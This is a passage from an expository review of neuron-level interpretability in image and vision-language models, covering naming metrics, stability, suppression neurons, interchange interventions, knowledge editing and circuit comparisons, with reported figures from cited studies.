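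Researchers can avoid this bias with a third set of pictures. They can rank neurons on one set, choose the score, cutoff and layers on another, and use the third only once, for the final result. They could also make these choices in advance, or publish the results of all 80 versions so that readers can see how much the effect depends on the choices.

Choosing which concepts to report creates a similar bias. If a study tests 25 concepts at the 5% significance threshold and none has a true effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 72%, assuming the tests are independent. Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat selective reporting as a separate bias from circular analysis, because each reported result may be accurate on its own. Researchers can avoid this bias by listing every concept they tested, correcting for the number of tests, and retesting the concepts that seemed to show an effect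 on new pictures.

An average can also hide that an effect comes from only some of the data. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal online note, describes a sparse autoencoder feature tested on sentences like the earlier one in which John gives Mary a drink. On average across the test sentences, the feature seemed important for choosing the right name, but its activations showed that it was involved only when the names came in one of two possible orders.

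Similarly, if ablating a set of neurons lowers accuracy on dogs by 10 percentage points, the whole drop may come from poodles. This would happen if poodles made up a fifth of the pictures and accuracy on them fell by 50 points. The note recommends reporting the variance along with the average. Results for each breed would be more informative, although the note warns that testing many possible explanations for the variation can produce false positives.

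### Names based on the strongest images

Researchers often name a neuron after the images that activate it most. For example, a neuron might be tested on 100,000 pictures, 1,000 of which show dogs. Its activation is 10 on 20 of the dog pictures, 5 on 10,000 pictures of grass without dogs, and 0 on the rest. The 20 pictures that activate it most all show dogs, but it is inactive on 98% of the dog pictures, and more than 99% of its total activation comes from the pictures of grass without dogs.

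In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested 18 measures of how well a description fits a neuron. They took neurons matched to a suitable concept and changed the labels that mark which inputs show it. In the missing-labels test, they removed a random half of the labels to simulate a description that is too specific. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the number of labels by also labeling random inputs, which simulates a description that is too general. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases.

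They counted a measure as passing if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, in real networks and in simulations of perfect neurons. A fall had to exceed 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the score fell in real networks, in percent:

| Measure | Labels missing | Labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most activating inputs that show the concept | 98.7 | 0.0 |
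| Share of inputs showing the concept that activate the neuron | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8 | 99.3 |
| Correlation, on a mix of top and random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 |
| Correlation, without favouring top inputs | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Intersection over union | 93.6 | 99.8 |

Judging a neuron's name by its top images is equivalent to using the first measure, which never detected the added labels. If all the top images show dogs, they also all show animals, so "animal" scores as well as "dog". A common shortcut is to calculate the correlation on a mix of the most activating inputs and random ones. This has a similar weakness, because it greatly overrepresents the most activating inputs.

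Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Most of the others failed because they work poorly for rare concepts. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on the 0.1% of pictures that show dogs and 0 on all others, so its mean activation difference for "dog" is 1. If half of the dog pictures lose their labels, the labelled pictures still average 1 and the unlabelled ones average only 0.0005, so the difference falls only to 0.9995. A high mean activation difference for "poodle" therefore doesn't show that a neuron prefers poodles to other dogs.

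Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on neurons whose concept is known, such as those in a classifier's output layer. They scored how well each measure ranked correct names above incorrect ones, where 1 is a perfect score. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, compared with 0.70 for the mean activation difference and 0.67 for the share of top inputs.

Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed, for example, but Oikarinen and colleagues warn that it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. They also point out that checking names with generated pictures, as Ji and colleagues did for image classifiers, favours names that are too specific. Pictures generated from the word "poodle" can show that poodles activate a neuron, but not whether other dogs do too. To evaluate a name fairly, researchers should take a measure that passes both tests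 and apply it to images that they did not use to choose the name and that cover the neuron's whole activation range.

### Would other images give the same name?

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how much a neuron's name depends on the particular images. They used the bootstrap, which draws a new collection of the same size at random from the original one, so that some images appear more than once and others not at all. They drew 100 such collections and named each neuron 100 times. The table shows how often the most frequent name came up, followed by the number of names needed to cover 90% of the runs:

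| Naming method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% / 3.1 | 51.2% / 5.9 | 53.7% / 5.6 |
| Network Dissection | 79.2% / 2.1 | 91.3% / 1.3 | 27.8% / 7.0 |

In most of these combinations, a single run would fairly often give a neuron a different name. The names sometimes had similar meanings. One ResNet-50 neuron was named "python", "reptiles" or "sculpture" depending on the number of images, which ranged from 100 to 50,000.

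Yan and colleagues also calculated how many images a reliable name requires. The simplest case is accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron is active if and only if the concept is present. With $n$ independent images and $|C|$ candidate names, the measured accuracy of every name is within

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For 20,000 names and a probability of 95%, this margin is 0.08 with 1,000 images and 0.01 with 50,000. For intersection over union, only images that activate the neuron or show the concept count towards $n$. If there are 100 of these, the margin is 0.26, so the best name could easily win by chance.

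Accuracy has the smallest margin of the measures compared, but it failed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. Most images neither activate a given neuron nor show a given concept, so a name that describes the neuron poorly can still have high accuracy. A measure can therefore give very consistent results without identifying the right concept.

Yan and colleagues suggest reporting a set of likely names for each neuron instead of one. This seems sensible, but their guarantee that the set contains the right name is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the right name is on the original list and treats the 100 runs as independent. All the runs use images from the same collection, so if most of the dogs in it are on grass, they will be on grass in most of the resampled collections too.

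### Neurons that respond to what is missing

The images that activate a neuron most can't show what suppresses it. Suppose a neuron's activation is the evidence for a Border Collie minus the evidence for a Leonberger, another breed of dog. Its top images will show Border Collies and no Leonbergers, like those of a neuron that responds only to Border Collies.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. They looked for such neurons in three image classifiers. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. The patch was either random or one of the eight image patches that activated the unit least. The table shows the average activation, and how many units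 differed significantly between the two kinds of patch:

| | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random patch | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Least activating patch | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |
| Units affected | 512 of 512 | 2,036 of 2,048 | 615 of 768 |

This is good evidence that suppression is common, but it doesn't show that nearly every unit encodes the absence of a nameable concept. Some patches will lower the activation of almost any unit with negative input weights, and Hesse and colleagues chose the most extreme ones. The result for ViT-B/16 is also weaker, because they used the lowest activation among all image tokens. A patch could lower that minimum through its own tokens without affecting the unit's response to the rest of the image.

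They also examined which patches suppressed units important for recognising a particular class. In the examples they show, these patches came from similar classes, such as Leonbergers for a unit important for Border Collies. However, they chose three of the eight patches by hand to make each example easier to interpret, and acknowledge that this may make the units look more consistent than they are.

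Suppression also affects the classifier's answers. Hesse and colleagues took images that ResNet-50 classified correctly, found the most important unit for each, and pasted the eight patches that activated that unit least along the image's border. The answer changed for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of this difference could be due to the patches adding evidence for another class. When the researchers kept every unit's activation at or below its original value, the answer changed for 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

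Hesse and colleagues recommend looking at a neuron's least activating images as well as its most activating ones, using values from before the activation function because a ReLU would hide differences between negative values. They did not test vision-language models, but the scores used to select neurons in those models can also miss neurons that signal a concept through low activation. For example, if a decoder neuron is active on pictures from every country except Ireland, its activation probability is lowest for Ireland, so ConAct would never select it as an Irish neuron, even if the model used the neuron's inactivity to recognise Irish pictures.

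## What evidence beyond ablation would show a mechanism?

Suppose a team selects 1,000 dog neurons using one set of pictures, ablates them on another, and finds that only the answers about dogs get worse. The team knows that the model uses these neurons for dogs, but not what the neurons do. They might detect dogs by combining evidence such as ears and snouts, or only pass on a result that earlier neurons computed. They might supply the word "dog" when the model is about to answer, or lower the score of a rival answer such as "cat". In all four cases, ablating the neurons would make the model's answers about dogs worse.

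### What a mechanism has to include

Hu and colleagues break the step from such a finding to a mechanism into a series of separate inferences. The ablation already supports one of them, that the model uses the information and doesn't merely contain it. The same distinction matters in the brain, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity across large parts of the human visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the object.

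The neurons' role is harder to infer. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Silencing one of the bird's song regions immediately disrupts its singing, but after permanent damage to the region, the song recovers. The sudden silencing apparently also disrupts the circuits that receive signals from the region, which makes the region look more important than it is. Ablating neurons in a network is similar, because the later layers have no chance to adapt. Researchers could briefly retrain the ablated model and see how much of the ability returns, although the training might also teach the model a new way to recognise dogs.

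A mechanism also includes how its components depend on one another, which Hu and colleagues call its organisation. When mice have to wait before making a movement, activity in both halves of the brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, the activity went off course but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the wait ended. Either half can therefore maintain the activity and restore it in the other, which neither experiment would have shown alone. Researchers could test two sets of dog neurons the same way, by disturbing each set and then both, and recording the other set's activations as well as the model's answer.

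Hu and colleagues also ask which parts of an explanation stay the same in a different task, a larger model or a second training run. Individual components often change while the algorithm they carry out stays fairly constant. A list of 1,000 dog neurons applies to only one trained model, but a statement such as "middle layers combine the parts of the animal and later layers turn the result into a word" could be true of many. The idea that neurons are the right unit to study is also a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still decode task details from the remaining activity after excluding the neurons that respond selectively to those details.

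### Copying values from one picture to another

An interchange intervention can distinguish between several of the four accounts. As in activation patching, researchers copy the chosen neurons' activations from the model's run on one picture into its run on another, but they first predict the specific new answer the model will give. With an ablation, they usually predict only that the model will do worse.

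In an invented example, a model gives a photograph of a cat 8 points for "cat", 4 for "rabbit" and 3 for "dog". The researchers replace the activations of the model's 1,000 dog neurons with those the same neurons had on a photograph of a dog in the same position. They then repeat the experiment but ask whether the animal barks or meows. The table shows what each account predicts if the neurons are worth 6 points.

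| What the neurons do | "dog" | "cat" | "rabbit" | Animal named | Sound chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Nothing copied) | 3 | 8 | 4 | Cat | Meow |
| Detect dogs | 9 | 8 | 4 | Dog | Bark |
| Pass on the result | 9 | 8 | 4 | Dog | Bark |
| Supply the word "dog" | 9 | 8 | 4 | Dog | Meow |
| Suppress the word "cat" | 3 | 2 | 4 | Rabbit | Meow |

If the neurons suppress "cat", the model switches to "rabbit", which no other account predicts. The test can show this only because the researchers included a third animal. If the only options were "dog" and "cat", "dog" would win by 3 points to 2, and all four accounts would predict the same answer. The logit difference, a common measure that subtracts one answer's score from another's, also can't distinguish raising "dog" from suppressing "cat", because the difference grows by 6 points whether "dog" gains 6 or "cat" loses 6.

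Asking what sound the animal makes identifies neurons that only supply the word "dog". Neurons that encode that the animal is a dog should also affect the model's answers about its bark, diet or size. In a multiple-choice test, researchers should also change the order of the options between the run with the dog picture and the run with the cat picture. Suppose "dog" is option A in the dog run and option C in the cat run. When activations are copied from the dog run into the cat run, neurons that encode the animal will lead the model to answer C, and neurons that encode the letter will lead it to answer A.

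It is harder to tell whether the neurons detect dogs themselves or pass on a result from earlier neurons, because they carry the same information in both cases. The researchers have to intervene earlier in the model. They could copy the signals for ears and snout from the dog run into the cat run, while holding any earlier neurons that already respond to whole dogs at their cat values. If the 1,000 neurons still switch to their dog values, they probably combine the parts themselves. If they stay at their cat values, they depend on the earlier neurons. The test can mislead if the researchers miss one of those earlier neurons, because that neuron could still pass on the result.

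A failed interchange is hard to interpret. The 1,000 neurons may carry the right information, but if other neurons duplicate the signal, they will still indicate a cat, and the answer may not change. Copying more neurons makes success more likely but less informative. If researchers copied the entire residual stream after some layer, at every position, the model would certainly answer "dog", because the remaining layers would receive the same input as they do for the dog picture. Researchers therefore also need to copy control sets of the same number of neurons, and to check that copying from one cat picture to another leaves the answer unchanged.

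### Neurons for four kinds of reasoning

Han and colleagues came close to a neuron-level interchange when they tested the sets of neurons they had selected in text-only language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their tasks cover four areas for which people use different brain networks: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

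While the model worked on a problem from another task, the researchers replaced the selected neurons' values with those from a version of the problem with a different answer. For example, if neurons selected using addition problems also matter for division, copying their values from "486 / 18" into "666 / 18" should push the answer from 37 towards 27. The table shows how much accuracy fell, in percent.

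| Source of the neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The overall average of 25.9% for tasks in the same domain mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 pairs of a source task and a test task. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19%.

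The selected sets also overlapped more within a domain. The number of shared neurons, divided by the number in at least one of the two sets, averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Since the sets are equally large, two tasks from the same domain shared about 23% of their neurons, and two from different domains shared about 6%.

Tasks from the same domain also use similar words, which might explain the overlap. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with GPT-2, an old model that can represent the meanings of words but fails the reasoning tasks. They found only a division between language and everything else, so vocabulary is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But they scored neurons only at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. This misses neurons that contribute while the model processes the problem, and it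 favours neurons that promote a type of answer, so part of the overlap between arithmetic tasks may come from producing numbers rather than from calculating.

The test may also have had the two-option problem. Han and colleagues put the chance of getting both versions of a problem right by guessing at 25%, which suggests that the model chose between two answers. In that case, the test could not distinguish neurons that support the right answer from neurons that suppress the wrong one.

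The study is good evidence that related tasks depend on some of the same neurons, but it doesn't trace how those neurons are connected. Language neurons were also common in early layers, and Han and colleagues suggest that the model first parses the text and then reasons about it. They leave it to later work to test how information flows between these two steps.

### Does a successful edit settle the matter?

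Pan and colleagues edited the few neurons that contribute most to a noun in LLaVA and InstructBLIP, to make a model call a cat a monkey, for example. If such an edit works, it may seem to show where the model recognises cats. They first added random noise to the output vectors of the top five neurons for each noun in LLaVA's caption of a tree against a blue sky. Noise in the neurons for "leaves" or "sky" produced a readable caption without that word, while noise in the neurons for "tree" or "branches" produced nonsense. Noise in five random neurons left the caption unchanged.

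They then replaced the noise with a calculated change $\Delta w$ to each neuron's output vector. To turn "cat" into "monkey", they minimised

$$a\,(w_{\text{out}}+\Delta w)\cdot(u_{\text{cat}}-u_{\text{monkey}})+\beta\lVert\Delta w\rVert$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation, $u$ is a word's unembedding vector, and $\beta$ determines how strongly the method avoids large changes. Both models had described a white cat sleeping in a tree, and after the edit they described a white monkey sleeping there. In another example, Pan and colleagues edited LLaVA using one picture of a bird. LLaVA then also called a bird in a second picture a cat or a horse, depending on the edit, but described a river without birds as before.

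These edits show that the neurons are active when the model is about to name the animal, and that their output reaches the answer. But the formula is designed to change the words' scores directly, so it can give a neuron a role it didn't have. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 whenever the model is about to say "cat", but its output vector is unrelated to "cat" or "monkey" and adds nothing to their scores. If the edit gives this vector a match of −1 with "cat" and 1 with "monkey", the neuron lowers the score for "cat" by 2 and raises the score for "monkey" by 2. Applying the same edit to other neurons that are equally active at that moment would show whether the effect is specific to the selected ones.

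The captions also suggest that the edits changed the word the model used but not what it recognized. When the target word was "clock", InstructBLIP described a white clock sleeping in a tree, and it wrote the same about food and a computer, so it apparently still processed the picture as one of a sleeping animal. LLaVA described an iPhone lying on a tree stump, which makes more sense, but that may be because a model also adapts each word to what it has already written.

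Steering has the same limitation, as with the feature that made LLaVA write about pencils when strongly amplified.

#### Editing where the fact is not stored

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that the best place to edit a model is where it stores the information. The test used 652 facts that the text-only language model GPT-J recalls correctly, such as which country a university is in.

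To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, which copies activations between runs much as an interchange does. They added noise to the name of the subject, so that the model could no longer recall the fact. They then copied in the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers from the undisturbed run and measured how much of the right answer's lost probability came back:

$$\text{tracing effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noised}}}$$

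If the noise lowers the probability of "Spain" from 0.9 to 0.1 and copying raises it to 0.5, the effect is 0.5.

Next, they made the model give a false answer by editing it at different layers with ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one MLP layer. This worked at almost every layer. On average, editing layer 6, the usual choice, raised the probability of the false answer by 99% of the maximum possible amount. Editing any other layer they tested, except the last, raised it by more than 96% of the maximum.

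Tracing a fact to a layer hardly predicted whether editing that layer would succeed. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures alone would be fairly weak evidence, because there is little left to predict when almost every edit succeeds. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edits, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for the tracing effect to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The clearest positive relationship appeared when they trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise,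 which is the edit most like causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They conclude that causal tracing answers a different question from editing, not that it is wrong. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model recalls it, whereas editing shows where a change in the weights can alter the answer. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where a fact is stored unless the same edit fails elsewhere. Their study concerns whole layers and text, so it doesn't show that the same is true of neurons that respond to pictures.

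#### Separate neurons for text and pictures

More recent results from vision-language models point the same way. In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited facts about people and things in InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. For each fact, they ranked neurons by Pan and colleagues' contribution score, once on a text-only question that named the subject and once on a picture with a question that referred to the subject only indirectly, for example as "the person in the photo".

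In InstructBLIP, the top 1,000 neurons for text and for pictures had an overlap of 0.022, where 1 would mean identical sets, while in Qwen-VL the overlap was about 0.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models hold knowledge about a subject in separate pathways for text and images. This would explain why edits made with a picture often fail without it. With FiNE, an earlier neuron-editing method, 86.5% of edits in InstructBLIP succeeded on questions with a picture, but 68.3% succeeded on text alone.

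The neurons may also differ simply because one prompt contains a picture and the other doesn't. When Fu and colleagues added the subject's name to the question about the picture, the neurons in InstructBLIP stayed almost the same (an overlap of 0.93). Ranking neurons on the text question paired with an irrelevant picture would show how much of the difference concerns the knowledge itself.

Their method, DECODE, first edits the image neurons using questions about pictures, then the text neurons using text questions. The results after the first step hardly fit the idea of separate pathways. In InstructBLIP, editing only the image neurons changed the answers to 86.7% of text-only questions, almost as many as editing only the text neurons (88.7%). In LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 63.9% and 65.9%.

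The choice of neurons seemed to matter more for questions with pictures. Editing only the image neurons succeeded on 84.0% of these questions in InstructBLIP and 88.5% in LLaVA-1.5, compared with 60.7% and 25.8% for the text neurons. But each step also uses its own kind of training question, so the difference might come from the training questions rather than the neurons.

Fu and colleagues also compared DECODE with ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't localise anything. The table shows, in percent, the success rates on text-only questions and on questions with pictures, and how similar the answers to unrelated questions remained.

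| Method | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.2 / 99.4 / 26.5 | 99.7 / 100.0 / 20.7 | 98.2 / 98.8 / 3.9 |
| FiNE | 68.3 / 86.5 / 44.5 | 92.7 / 97.0 / 31.0 | 79.8 / 92.3 / 18.5 |
| DECODE | 96.3 / 91.7 / 45.8 | 94.5 / 91.1 / 55.0 | 92.7 / 97.6 / 81.2 |

Fine-tuning changed the target answers more reliably than DECODE but damaged unrelated answers much more. Localisation may therefore be more useful for limiting side effects than for making an edit work. However, DECODE's training also penalises changes to the model's original predictions, which could explain part of its advantage. Editing the same number of random neurons with the same penalty would show how much the choice of neurons contributes.

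### Following the signal through the network

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared how Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B solve the same task when it is given as an image and as text. One of the five tasks is counting objects, such as the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. For each version of a task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of neurons and attention heads that is enough to perform it. They treated each component separately at each token position, so a neuron could belong to the circuit on the image tokens but not on the question tokens.

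The researchers ranked the components with a version of attribution patching. To test whether a circuit made up of the highest-ranked components was enough for the task, they left those components unchanged and replaced the activations of all the others with those from a prompt with a different answer. The circuit was enough if the model still preferred the original answer about as strongly as before. They kept the smallest circuit that preserved more than 80% of this preference. On average, it contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images.

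The text and image circuits had little in common. After correction for chance, their overlap was close to zero at the positions of the list or image, 12% at the question, and 38% at the last position, where the model produces its answer.

Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts of the text and image circuits. For example, they replaced the components that the image circuit uses to process the question with those from the text circuit. The circuit still worked almost as well, and swapping the components at the last position also did little harm. But when they swapped the components that process the list or image itself, the circuit worked no better than with random components.

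A small overlap between two sets therefore doesn't show that they do different things. The two sets shared only 12% of their components at the question, yet either could do the job. Similarly, the small overlap between text and image neurons in InstructBLIP doesn't prove that the model stores its knowledge twice. A concept-selective set might also be only one of several that could perform the same function.

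The exchange shows which groups of components are enough at each stage, from the image to the question to the answer. It doesn't show what any single neuron computes, or which neuron passes its output to which, because these circuits include components but not the connections between them. The test also uses the logit difference, so it can't separate components that support the right answer from those that suppress the wrong one.

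Nikankin and colleagues used their results to predict the effect of a new intervention. They had found that the representations of an image come to resemble those of the matching text only in later layers, after the model has used them to process the question. If this delay makes the models worse with images than with text, providing the later representations sooner should improve accuracy on images. They ran each image prompt once, recorded the activations of the image tokens in late layers, and ran the prompt again with these activations inserted into earlier layers. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text.

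The gain was 17.8 points for Pixtral on judging the mood of a scene, but only 0.3 for Qwen2-VL on recalling facts about pictured people and landmarks. Small gains like this may be due to chance, because the researchers chose the best of many combinations of layers, up to 585 in a decoder with 28 layers. Doing the same with text prompts helped less in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, although the models also had less room to improve on text.

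#### How writing reaches CLIP's output

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) intervened on a connection instead of switching off a component. They wanted to know how the word "goose", written across a picture of a cat, leads CLIP to classify the cat as a goose. They trained a network similar to a sparse autoencoder to split each attention head's output into features, then looked for heads whose features respond to writing.

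They used two clues, neither of which requires labelled images. One is how similar the images that activate a feature are. A feature for Siamese cats is active on pictures that look alike, whereas a feature for a written name may be active on pictures that have only the writing in common. The other clue is which patches the feature depends on. Liu and colleagues pasted text onto pictures at known positions, and calculated how a feature's input $b$ would change if the head paid more attention to patch $j$:

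$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j}=a_j\,(g_j-b),\qquad b=\sum_i a_i\,g_i$$

Here $a_j$ is the patch's attention weight, $s_j$ is the score that determines it, and $g_j$ measures how well the patch's content matches the feature. If a patch containing part of a word has an attention weight of 0.2 and a match of 3, and $b$ is 1, the result is 0.4, so more attention to the patch would strengthen the feature. The researchers looked for heads whose features depend much more on patches with writing than on other patches.

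They then shifted these heads' attention from the image patches to the class token, so that the heads carried less information from the patches to the output. In tests on five versions of CLIP and four sets of pictures with misleading text, accuracy improved by up to 46.9%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by no more than about 1%, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation. The loss on ordinary pictures fell to almost zero when they intervened only if a head contributed unusually strongly to the class token, compared with its contribution on pictures without text.

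This is good evidence for one link in a mechanism: particular heads carry information about writing from the patches to the class token. It doesn't show which neurons turn strokes into letters and words before the heads carry that information. Gandelsman and colleagues found that neurons in CLIP act largely through later attention heads, so researchers could test whether neurons that respond to writing act through these particular heads. They would ablate the neurons once in the normal model and once with the heads already suppressed. If the neurons affect the output only through these heads, the second ablation should change almost nothing. If it still has a large effect, the neurons must also affect the output by another route.
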